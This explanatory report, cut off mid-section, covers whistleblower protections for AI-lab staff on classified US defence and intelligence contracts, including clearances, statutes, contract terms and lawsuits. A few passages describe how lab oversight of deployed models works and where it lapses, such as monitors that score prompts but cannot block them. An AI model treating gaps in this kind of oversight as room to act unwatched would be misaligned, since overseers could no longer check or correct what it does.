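# Whistleblowing on classified and national-security AI work at private labs

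## What classified work do AI labs do, and who there can see it?

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of from inside an organisation. When the facts are classified, an employee who describes them to a reporter, or even to a colleague without the right clearance, may be committing a crime. In the United States, this problem long concerned mainly soldiers, intelligence officers and the staff of traditional defence contractors. It now also concerns AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic have all worked for the US military, and some of that work runs on classified networks. The main customer for this work is the Department of Defense, which the present administration also calls the Department of War.

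### Clearances, inspectors general and whistleblower laws

Classified information is restricted by US law because its release could damage national security. The German broadcaster DW lists three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The Department of Defense also assigns an "impact level" to the computer systems that hold its data. Levels 4 and 5 are for unclassified material, some of it sensitive. Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is for more tightly restricted data.

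To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance, which is the government's decision that he or she is eligible for access. An employer can request a clearance but cannot grant one. The person also needs a reason to see that particular document, a condition known as need-to-know. Two cleared engineers at neighbouring desks may therefore be unable to discuss their projects with each other, and even a chief executive has no access without a need to know.

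A company needs a facility clearance before it can support classified projects. Anthropic received one at the Top Secret level after 18 months of vetting by a Defense Department agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. A facility clearance does not give researchers access to classified material if they lack personal clearances.

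An inspector general investigates wrongdoing within an agency. The Department of Defense, several intelligence agencies, and the intelligence community as a whole (the agencies and units that do US intelligence work) each have one. Their main advantage for a cleared employee is that their offices can have investigators with the clearances to hear the complaint, which journalists and ordinary employment lawyers usually lack.

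Whistleblower laws establish permitted channels by naming who may receive a report and what kinds of problem it may describe. They also ban reprisal, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of clearance or other harm inflicted because of the report. A report is a protected disclosure when both its content and its recipient fit the law. An employee may have a lawful channel for a complaint but no remedy if the company fires him for using it. Lab staff face this risk as contractor employees, who work for a company that works for the government and are covered by different rules from government employees.

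### From prototypes to classified networks

Intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The larger deals came in July 2025, when the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as recipients of awards worth up to $200 million each, though the government could pay much less. The awards were for building prototypes. OpenAI's was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible instrument that is legally distinct from an ordinary procurement contract. This distinction affects which whistleblower law covers the staff.

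Some of the resulting work is unclassified, including GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI platform, which more than 1.3 million personnel had used by May 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August. The harder reporting problems arise on the classified networks, where the dispute over terms also arose.

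In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every departmental contract for AI services within 180 days. Defense One (2026) explained that a use of AI would then need to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. The memorandum, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, also called for models free from usage policies (labs' lists of forbidden uses) that might limit lawful military applications. Under the new terms, the supplier could no longer forbid what the law allowed. Whether this also narrows what an employee can report as wrongdoing is a separate question.

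Anthropic's policy for military customers already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In talks that began in autumn 2025, the company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enables surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. That afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems through their suppliers.

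Anthropic challenged the designation under two statutes in two courts, which issued opposite rulings. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*); one judge dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

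Anthropic's competitors xAI and OpenAI both reached deals for classified systems in February, xAI first and OpenAI on the 27th. In late April Google reportedly agreed to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose", though The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traces that wording to one anonymous source. On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight suppliers for networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some accounts list seven because Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released a model when it got its agreement.

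That list still appears to be the latest official one as of early December 2026, but use of the models has changed since May. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that the move off Anthropic was about 90 per cent complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that users of Maven, a military system supplied by the software company Palantir, had switched to ChatGPT and Grok.

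News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Department of Defense, was starting to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model while the blacklisting was in force. OpenAI says its February agreement does not cover the NSA or the department's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement.

Few people outside the companies and the department have read the full terms. In a letter to Hegseth of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had told Congress only that the eight agreements allow lawful operational use on classified systems, and she asked for the full text. An engineer or lawyer at a lab who has read the company's agreement may therefore know more about it than the committees that oversee the department.

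### Inside the contract papers

Much of the public information comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, draws on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted paperwork for the four July 2025 deals and their later amendments.

All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information, which makes them closer to a joint project than a software sale. The labs could receive datasets for testing models on military tasks, along with briefings on operational missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief the department on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI, and such briefings could take place in classified or unclassified settings. Lab staff on these projects may therefore learn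 a good deal about military plans, and an employee's complaint could be about those plans or about the model.

The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection has some force, because if the department relies on a company's own forecast, an employee who thinks the forecast is wrong may be one of the few people able to correct it.

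A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement covers deployment on classified networks. It allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The government blacked out all of the amendment's section headed "System Oversight". The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network documents, which may include one.

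The most contested clause, in a contract version numbered P00003, calls for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a military request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the records request had excluded drafts, that nothing in the release was marked as a draft, and that a Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed the document was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the reporter had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says the text was an early proposal that it rejected and that the final agreement omits it. The department also calls the document a draft. A separate document, signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003 but does not show which one.

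The clause's status is still unresolved, but even by OpenAI's account the department asked for it, which gives staff some evidence of what the customer wants. OpenAI also said that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

### Who can see the model at work

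Cleared engineers whom a lab places with the customer have the best view of the classified work. They can watch the model handle real tasks, hear what officers want from it and notice where it fails. Need-to-know rules still limit what they see to their own project.

A lab may see almost nothing of how its model is used on a classified network. When a business uses a chatbot over the internet, its prompts normally go to servers where the developer can run monitoring software. A classified network is cut off from the public internet, and the customer controls who has access. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic hands a finished version of Claude to the department or a main contractor. The department and outside cloud providers then test it without Anthropic's supervision and put it into service. From then on, Anthropic cannot read the prompts,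 change the model or shut it down. Moving to a new version requires replacing the whole model.

Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare were promises in a contract and had no technical enforcement. If a user had broken one, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from somebody with access. The company had an interest in stressing its lack of control, since the government was accusing it of being a potential saboteur. But the government offered no evidence to the contrary, and the court treated the point as undisputed.

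OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with safety software that the company runs and updates. OpenAI claims that this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Cleared engineers work alongside the customer, with cleared safety and alignment researchers (specialists in making models behave as intended) "in the loop". OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The published clauses allow "all lawful purposes" and tie particular uses to existing law and policy. On 2 March OpenAI added language against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the parties had not yet formally signed it.

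If this works as described, it is a real difference, because it would put people who understand the model close to its use. It is hard to check because, in its statement, OpenAI doesn't say how many researchers are cleared, which records they can read, whether they can halt a use they think improper, or whom they would tell. The contract's oversight section might cover some of this, but the government blacked it out.

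A later presidential order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that their personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies would still be allowed to monitor a model. Software that blocks a military user's request seems closer to what the order prohibits, and the public documents don't make clear how OpenAI's control over its safety software fits with the order.

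Google's terms seem to leave the company with less control. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI unit, DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google had accepted that it cannot veto uses and had committed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, quoted Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who read the agreement the same way and thought it more permissive than OpenAI's. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undercut its assurances.

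The researchers who built a model may have no security clearance, so they know its weaknesses well but little about its military uses. One Google DeepMind researcher, speaking anonymously to Nolan, said that colleagues were asking whether their systems would end up in uses they consider dangerous and "cannot see or verify". This is a problem for any reporting system because the people best able to recognise a technical failure may never see it, and an officer or engineer who does see it may take it for normal behaviour.

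Managers negotiate the terms, so they know what the company has promised, but they may not know what the customer does. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

Asking can also put a lab's business at risk. In the memorandum that justified the blacklisting, Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. It is unclear from the record whether the comment concerned the model's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Labs that saw this happen have a commercial reason to discourage their staff from asking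 the customer similar questions.

### What staff have objected to

Employees have protested mostly about contract terms, which are the part of classified work they can see. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting. According to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had "deserved more deliberation than they got".

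In April, more than 560 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified military work. News of the deal broke the next day. The letter eventually drew about a thousand signatures, by the anonymous researcher's count, but management did not change its position. In 2018, a similar protest helped end Google's part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google has since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder for employees to organise. According to the DeepMind researcher, many colleagues did not know the new contract existed.

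These protests are good evidence of what worries staff, but they don't establish much about what happens on the classified networks. The employees in Nolan's reporting object to terms and possible uses, and none alleges a particular misuse they have seen. Some of what they fear may also be legal. Legal experts told Nolan that current US law allows government agencies to buy personal data from commercial brokers and have an AI system assemble it into a detailed picture of someone's life.

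## When is a lab employee on a defence contract protected from reprisal?

The main law protecting lab employees on defence contracts is section 4701 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It forbids a defence contractor to dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain people. Congress passed the first version in 1986 and has widened it several times. The law still has two large gaps for AI labs. It excludes most reports about intelligence work, and it may not cover the type of agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic got their 2025 awards.

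### Who is covered, and for reporting what

The law covers employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees, along with people working under personal services contracts. They don't need a security clearance or a role on the defence project. A safety researcher with neither who learns that her lab hid poor test results from the department still counts as an "employee of a contractor".

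The employee must report something that he or she "reasonably believes" is evidence of at least one of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a Department of Defense contract or grant
- a gross waste of the department's funds
- an abuse of authority relating to one of its contracts or grants
- a violation of law, rule or regulation related to a contract or grant, including the competition for a contract or its negotiation
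- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

An employee can be mistaken and still be protected. Courts generally ask whether a disinterested person could reasonably have reached the same conclusion from what the employee knew and could easily have found out. "Abuse of authority" is defined as an arbitrary and capricious use of authority that is inconsistent with the department's mission or with successful performance of a contract.

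The listed categories do not include broken promises. If a military user breaks a lab's policy against surveillance, an employee who reports it has to connect the breach to one of those categories, for example by showing that the surveillance was illegal or that officials were grossly mismanaging the contract. The "any lawful use" terms that the department now demands do not change the categories, but they leave employees with fewer facts to rely on, because conduct that would once have breached the contract may no longer do so.

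For contracts with civilian agencies, a parallel law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, gives nearly the same protection. Its categories of protected disclosure, as reprinted in the University of Maine System's *Enhancement of Employee Whistleblower Protection* (2017), refer to federal contracts and grants in general, and complaints go to the inspector general of the agency concerned. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023), a final rule from the DoD, GSA and NASA, made the matching protection in the government's purchasing rules permanent. If a lab sells to both the Army and the Department of Energy, the law that applies to an employee's report therefore depends on which contract the report concerns.

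### Who may receive the report

An employee who tells the wrong person loses the protection, however serious the wrongdoing. Section 4701 permits reports to:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress
- a Department of Defense employee responsible for overseeing or managing the contract
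- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the company whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

In 2013 Congress added company staff who are responsible for dealing with misconduct to the list of people who can receive a protected disclosure. This matters at AI labs, where many people would raise a worry internally before they considered going to the government. A compliance officer or in-house investigator should qualify, but a fellow researcher or a discussion channel open to the whole team usually won't. The head of a safety team is a doubtful case, because finding faults in a model is a different responsibility from finding misconduct by people. The list does not include journalists or AI-testing bodies outside the Department of Defense.

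Reporting to the customer's staff is also risky, because the officer who uses a model every day may have no responsibility for the contract under which the lab supplies it. An older dispute shows that protection can depend on this. John Edwards, an employee of the defence contractor SAIC, reported to department employees that co-workers were overbilling. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *DoD IG Narrowing Whistleblower Protections*, the company soon took him off all his projects and dismissed him by the end of 2011, although he had never had a negative review. The department's inspector general rejected his reprisal complaint.

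POGO, which campaigns for whistleblowers, argued that the people Edwards told did help to oversee or manage the contract. In its May 2014 letter, *POGO Urges Department of Defense IG to Broaden Its Interpretation*, it asked the inspector general to reverse what it called a narrow ruling on who can receive a protected disclosure. The case arose under the law as it stood before the 2013 changes, but the amended law still refers to responsibility for "contract oversight or management". An employee can avoid a dispute over whether the recipient qualifies by reporting to an inspector general.

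### What the law does about classified information

Section 4701 does not give anyone permission to disclose classified information. When Congress expanded the law in 2013, it added that the changes did not provide "any rights to disclose classified information not otherwise provided by law". The Department of Defense repeats the rule in its regulation, *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*.

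Whoever the employee reports to must be on the whistleblower list, and the secrecy rules must allow that recipient to have the information. A company's compliance officer may be on the list but have no clearance, or have a clearance but no need to know about the project. A court is also on the list, but an employee cannot lawfully put classified details into an ordinary court filing. Reporting to an inspector general's cleared investigators can meet both requirements.

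Under a 2021 provision, the department may award a contract for goods or services only if the company states that its internal confidentiality agreements do not stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the department's designated investigators. Employees also cannot sign away their rights under section 4701. According to the U.S. House of Representatives fact sheet *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, federal money cannot fund any "contract, grant, or agreement" that requires such a waiver. These rules do not release cleared employees from their secrecy obligations to the government.

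### From dismissal to lawsuit

An employee who suffers a reprisal first files a complaint with the department's inspector general, within three years of the reprisal. The complaint must be signed and must identify the company and the contract, the violation that led to the report, what the employee disclosed and to whom, and the nature and date of the reprisal. On a classified project, some of those details may be classified, so the employee may need to ask the inspector general's office how to deliver them before writing anything down.

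The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, doesn't allege a prohibited reprisal, or repeats one the employee has already taken to a court or another agency. The office has 180 days to report its findings, plus up to 180 more if the employee agrees. The head of the agency then has 30 days to deny relief or order the company to undo the reprisal, reinstate the employee with compensation and back pay, or pay the employee's legal costs. The company has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

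If the agency head denies relief, or 210 days pass after the complaint without an order, the employee can sue the company in federal district court. The court considers the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury. The inspector general's findings are admissible as evidence, so a poor investigation can still hurt the employee at trial.

The dates below are for an invented case. An engineer works at a lab that holds an ordinary procurement contract with a military office.

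| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The engineer tells the inspector general that the lab falsified test results it owed the department. |
| 1 February 2027 | The lab dismisses her. She has until 1 February 2030 to complain. |
| 1 March 2027 | She files a reprisal complaint with the inspector general. |
| 28 August 2027 | The inspector general's 180 days run out. |
| 27 September 2027 | The 210 days run out. If the department has issued no order, she can now go to court. |
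| 27 September 2029 | Her two years for filing the lawsuit end. |

If she had agreed to the full extension, the inspector general's report would have been due on 24 February 2028, and she could not have sued without an order until a month later. By then she would have been out of work for more than a year. Agreeing may still make sense, because a cleared investigator can examine evidence that she could never show to a jury.

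The rules on proof favour the employee more than those in most employment disputes. Section 4701 takes them from 5 U.S.C. 1221(e), which Congress wrote for federal employees. According to Zuckerman Law (2014), a firm that represents whistleblowers, the employee must prove four things by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not): she made a protected disclosure, the company knew of it, the company then acted against her, and the disclosure contributed to that decision.

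An employee's report need not have been the main reason for her dismissal. She can show the connection through timing and knowledge alone, for example by proving that the manager who dismissed her had learned of her report three weeks earlier. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the company says it dismissed her because she lost her security clearance, she faces a separate obstacle, because courts are reluctant to review clearance decisions, as in *Johnson v. Raytheon*.

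When a lab's engineers work inside military offices, a department official may ask the lab to remove one of them. Section 4701 forbids a reprisal made at an official's request, unless the request is a "nondiscretionary directive" that the official has authority to give. A lab that follows such a directive to take an engineer off a project may therefore have a defence even if the official was retaliating. The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* is meant to address this gap.

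### The NSA is excluded and an ordinary military office is not

Section 4701 does not apply to any element of the intelligence community. It also does not protect an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if the report relates to an intelligence activity, or if the employee discovered the facts while providing services to an intelligence agency.

The exclusion covers only part of the Department of Defense. The department's excluded elements include the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) and the intelligence branches of the armed services. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made the 2025 awards to the labs, is not an intelligence element and so is not excluded.

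A lab engineer might find that the company billed the department for safety tests it never ran, and report this to the department's inspector general. Section 4701 can protect the engineer if they work on a contract with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. An engineer on an NSA contract who makes the same report has to look for protection under other rules, which Congress and the president wrote for intelligence contractors.

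Mixed projects are harder to classify. According to the New York Times's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the department used Anthropic's technology under the $200 million pilot programme to analyse imagery and other intelligence data. An engineer on such a project may serve a military office and still come across material that an intelligence agency collected. If she reports that the agency collected it unlawfully, her report relates to an intelligence activity, and she loses the protection of section 4701 if her company is also a contractor of an intelligence agency. If the company is not, the exclusion, read literally, does not apply to her, because it covers only employees of intelligence contractors. She may have no way to find out whether her company has an intelligence contract, because the contract's existence could be classified.

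OpenAI's agreement with U.S. Cyber Command raises a similar problem. HigherGov (2025), a contracts database, recorded the agreement in October 2025 as worth up to $3.5 million. Cyber Command is a military command outside the intelligence community, but it works closely with the NSA.

### Does an "other transaction" count as a contract?

Most writing on section 4701 assumes a traditional defence contractor with a procurement contract, but AI labs often have a different kind of agreement. Anthropic describes its two-year award as a prototype "other transaction agreement". OpenAI's agreement takes the same form and now also covers classified work. Such agreements are becoming more common. According to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, a memorandum of March 2025 made other transactions one of the default ways to buy software.

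Congress created other transaction agreements to attract companies that did not want to follow the usual purchasing rules. Most procurement law does not apply to these agreements, and the parties negotiate terms that a normal contract would take from standard clauses. For an employee, the question is whether the whistleblower law still applies.

Section 4701 doesn't mention other transactions, and its definitions don't settle whether it covers them. It defines a "contract" as "a contract awarded by the head of an agency", a contractor as a person awarded one, and a grantee as a person awarded a grant.

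The case for coverage starts from the ordinary meaning of "contract". The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) lists as a myth that other transactions are not contracts. It explains that they are not procurement contracts but are "legally valid contracts" that either side can enforce. Castellano (2019) argued the same at length in *"Other Transactions" Are Government Contracts, and Why It Matters*. Congress did not write "procurement contract" in section 4701, and the section's evident purpose, to stop companies from punishing people who report the misuse of defence money, applies equally to both kinds of deal. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also announced the labs' deals as "contract awards", although a press release is weak evidence of legal status.

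The same guide also supports the argument against coverage, because it says that laws applying only to procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements do not apply to other transactions. Section 4701 is one of the acquisition laws, and it names grants separately, which suggests that Congress used "contract" to mean one type of instrument, not every binding agreement. Castellano himself accepted that the traditional procurement statutes do not apply to other transactions. He was arguing about other consequences of their being contracts, such as who can bind the government and which courts can hear a dispute.

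The department's earlier *OT Guide* (2002) is more direct. It listed the whistleblower law, under its old number, among the statutes "not necessarily applicable" to prototype other transactions. The list was only guidance, came with a warning to check each statute individually, and predates the law's expansions in 2008 and 2013. An opponent of coverage may find a stronger argument in another entry on the list, the Procurement Integrity Act, which deals with leaks of bid information. Congress later passed a provision applying that Act to other transactions, so the opponent can argue that Congress knew how to extend a procurement law to these agreements and did not do so for the whistleblower law.

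Courts have faced a related problem when losing bidders challenge an award. A federal court in Arizona refused to hear such a challenge in February 2020, and the Court of Federal Claims accepted one in August 2022, according to training slides from the Public Contracting Institute (2023). In response to the later ruling, *Hydraulics International*, the article *Saving Other Transaction Agreements from Bid Protest Review* (2024) called on Congress to define "procurement". Solosky and McCarty were still analysing the issue in *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)* (2026). These disputes depend on whether an agreement is connected to a procurement, which is different wording from section 4701, but they suggest that an agreement's label won't always decide the matter.

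The wording seems to favour coverage, but the history gives a company's lawyers a serious argument against it, and an employee would be unwise to risk a career on the outcome. The department's 2023 guide states that the industrial security rules apply to any other transaction involving classified information. A lab engineer doing such work must therefore follow the secrecy rules, even though the whistleblower law might not protect them.

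An employee may still be protected if the lab also holds an ordinary defence contract, because that makes the lab a "contractor" whatever else it has signed. Its staff could then make a protected report of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they learned of it on the prototype project, because that category of disclosure has no stated link to any particular contract. Anthropic's models also reached the department through Palantir's systems. A lab in that position might count as a subcontractor if the larger company held a procurement contract, though a firm that only licenses a standard product has a weaker case.

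Coverage can change while the work stays the same. After a successful prototype, the department may move to production under either a new other transaction or an ordinary contract, and section 4701 would apply to the ordinary contract. Under department rules, every contract, including those for commercial products, must also have a clause requiring the company to inform employees of their whistleblower rights. Other transactions don't automatically include this clause. The department and a lab could write the protections into their agreement, but it is uncertain whether that would let an employee sue if the statute did not.

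### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act avoids much of this uncertainty. It makes a company liable for knowingly submitting false claims for government money, and its definition of a claim covers a demand for payment "whether under a contract or otherwise". An invoice under an "other transaction" agreement should therefore count. The Act also has no general exclusion for intelligence agencies.

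In a qui tam suit, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and share in what it recovers. The employee files the complaint under seal and gives the Justice Department her evidence. The government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The company can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. The employee normally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government takes over and 25 to 30 per cent if she continues alone.

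The False Claims Act has its own ban on reprisals, which covers lawful steps taken to bring a reward suit under it or to stop a violation. An employee has three years to sue over a reprisal and doesn't have to complain to an inspector general first. If she wins, she is entitled to her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. She doesn't need to have filed a reward suit, so an engineer fired for trying to stop a false invoice could sue under this clause alone.

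The drawback is that the law covers only false claims. A lab that collects a payment by certifying that its model passed a test it failed may have made one, but there is probably no false claim if the model works as promised and the military uses it in a way the engineer considers reckless. The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay. Under the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, evidence that officials knew the truth and paid anyway counts strongly against the case. A department eager to deploy a model might well pay anyway.

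In 2024 a federal district judge in Florida held in *Zafirov* that the reward suits are unconstitutional because they give private people a power that belongs to properly appointed officials. That reasoning does not apply to the reprisal clause, under which employees sue for harm to themselves.

Filing a complaint under seal keeps it from the public, but the court's ordinary filing system is still unsuitable for classified material. An employee whose evidence is classified needs the Justice Department to arrange secure handling before she hands it over.

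### How the state secrets privilege can end a suit

Even an employee who meets every condition can lose because the evidence is secret. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep information out of a court case when there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. Under the modern rule, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953, the head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge decides whether to accept the claim.

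Only the government can assert the state secrets privilege, but it can do so in a lawsuit between an employee and a private company. Often the court excludes the secret evidence and the case continues. A judge will dismiss the case if the employee can no longer prove her claim, if the company would need the secret evidence to defend itself, or if a trial would put the secret at too much risk. The employee can therefore lose without any court deciding whether she was right.

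The defence contractor TRW fired Nira Schwartz, an engineer, in 1996. She sued under the False Claims Act, alleging that the company had faked results for software meant to distinguish enemy warheads from decoys. The government declined to take over her case and later invoked the state secrets privilege, and the court dismissed the suit. An AI engineer who sued a lab, alleging that it had exaggerated how well its model identifies targets, would run much the same risk of dismissal, because the test data that could prove the claim would also show an adversary where the system fails.

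An employee can sometimes argue a reprisal case without using classified information. She has to show that she reasonably believed she was reporting wrongdoing and that the company punished her for the report. Emails, dates and personnel records may be enough to show this. Her chances are better if she can describe the report in unclassified terms, such as "the company misreported test results", without saying what the tests measured.

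## What changes when the customer is an intelligence agency?

An engineer who suffers a reprisal for whistleblowing about her work on an NSA contract cannot sue her employer under section 4701. Her protection comes mainly from section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. It covers more kinds of wrongdoing than section 4701, but it gives her no right to sue and does not protect disclosures to several of the people she might want to tell. It also does not expressly authorize any official to make a private company reinstate her.

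### How the law came to cover contractors

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which protects most federal employees, excludes staff of the main intelligence agencies. Congress first covered them in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA), which let employees and contractor employees report an "urgent concern", a legal category of serious problem, to Congress through an inspector general. The ICWPA did not forbid reprisals. Someone who suffered one could only report it to Congress through the same procedure (Perry, *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, Congressional Research Service, 2014).

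In 2010 Congress created the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (ICIG) and banned reprisals for complaints to that office. DeVine (2024) writes in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, another paper for the research service, that the ban was less detailed than later laws.

President Obama issued the first detailed rules in October 2012 in *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information*, usually called Presidential Policy Directive 19 or PPD-19. Section A forbids agency officials to dismiss, demote or otherwise penalise "any employee serving in an Intelligence Community Element" for a protected disclosure. Section B forbids them to retaliate by interfering with an employee's eligibility for access to classified information.

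Sources disagree about whether PPD-19 protected contractor employees. The directive doesn't define "employee" or explicitly mention intelligence contractors. Perry concluded that its protections did not appear to cover them, and DeVine also reads it as excluding them. The question drew attention in 2013, when Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, leaked classified documents and claimed that official channels offered no protection to a contractor like him. The Project On Government Oversight wrote in *Does New Policy Protect Intelligence Whistleblowers* that the Obama administration had not yet clarified the point.

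The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence community, reads the directive more broadly. According to ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures*, PPD-19 protects both employees and contractors from reprisals in clearance decisions, and both can ask for an external review. ODNI took the same position in its rules for carrying out PPD-19, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection* (2016), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 120 (ICD 120). For clearance matters, ICD 120 uses an earlier executive order's definition of "employee", which includes the staff of industrial contractors and subcontractors.

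ODNI's reading fits the text of Section B better. PPD-19 defines eligibility for classified information partly by citing an executive order on safeguarding such information "with industry", which would have little purpose if Section B covered only government staff. Section A binds only officers and employees of government agencies, so a company that dismissed an engineer but left her clearance alone did not breach PPD-19 on either reading.

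In July 2014 Congress wrote much of PPD-19 into law, including in section 3234. It also extended protection to disclosures made to the congressional intelligence committees and their members. Section 3234 still protected only government employees.

Employees of intelligence contractors gained protection from dismissal in January 2018, when section 110 of Public Law 115-118, a statute that mainly renewed foreign surveillance powers, forbade their managers to punish them for protected disclosures. In March 2022, Congress extended the ban to agency officials who act against contractor staff, and to threats of punishment. Until then, an engineer's report to her own company's managers did not count as a protected disclosure. The March amendments protected reports to supervisors in her direct chain of command, and further amendments in December protected reports to the company's head and other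 responsible supervisors there.

### Which agencies and which employees

Section 3234 names the CIA, the NSA, the DIA, the NGA, the NRO and ODNI. It also covers any agency or unit whose principal function the president has determined to be foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It leaves out the FBI, which has separate rules.

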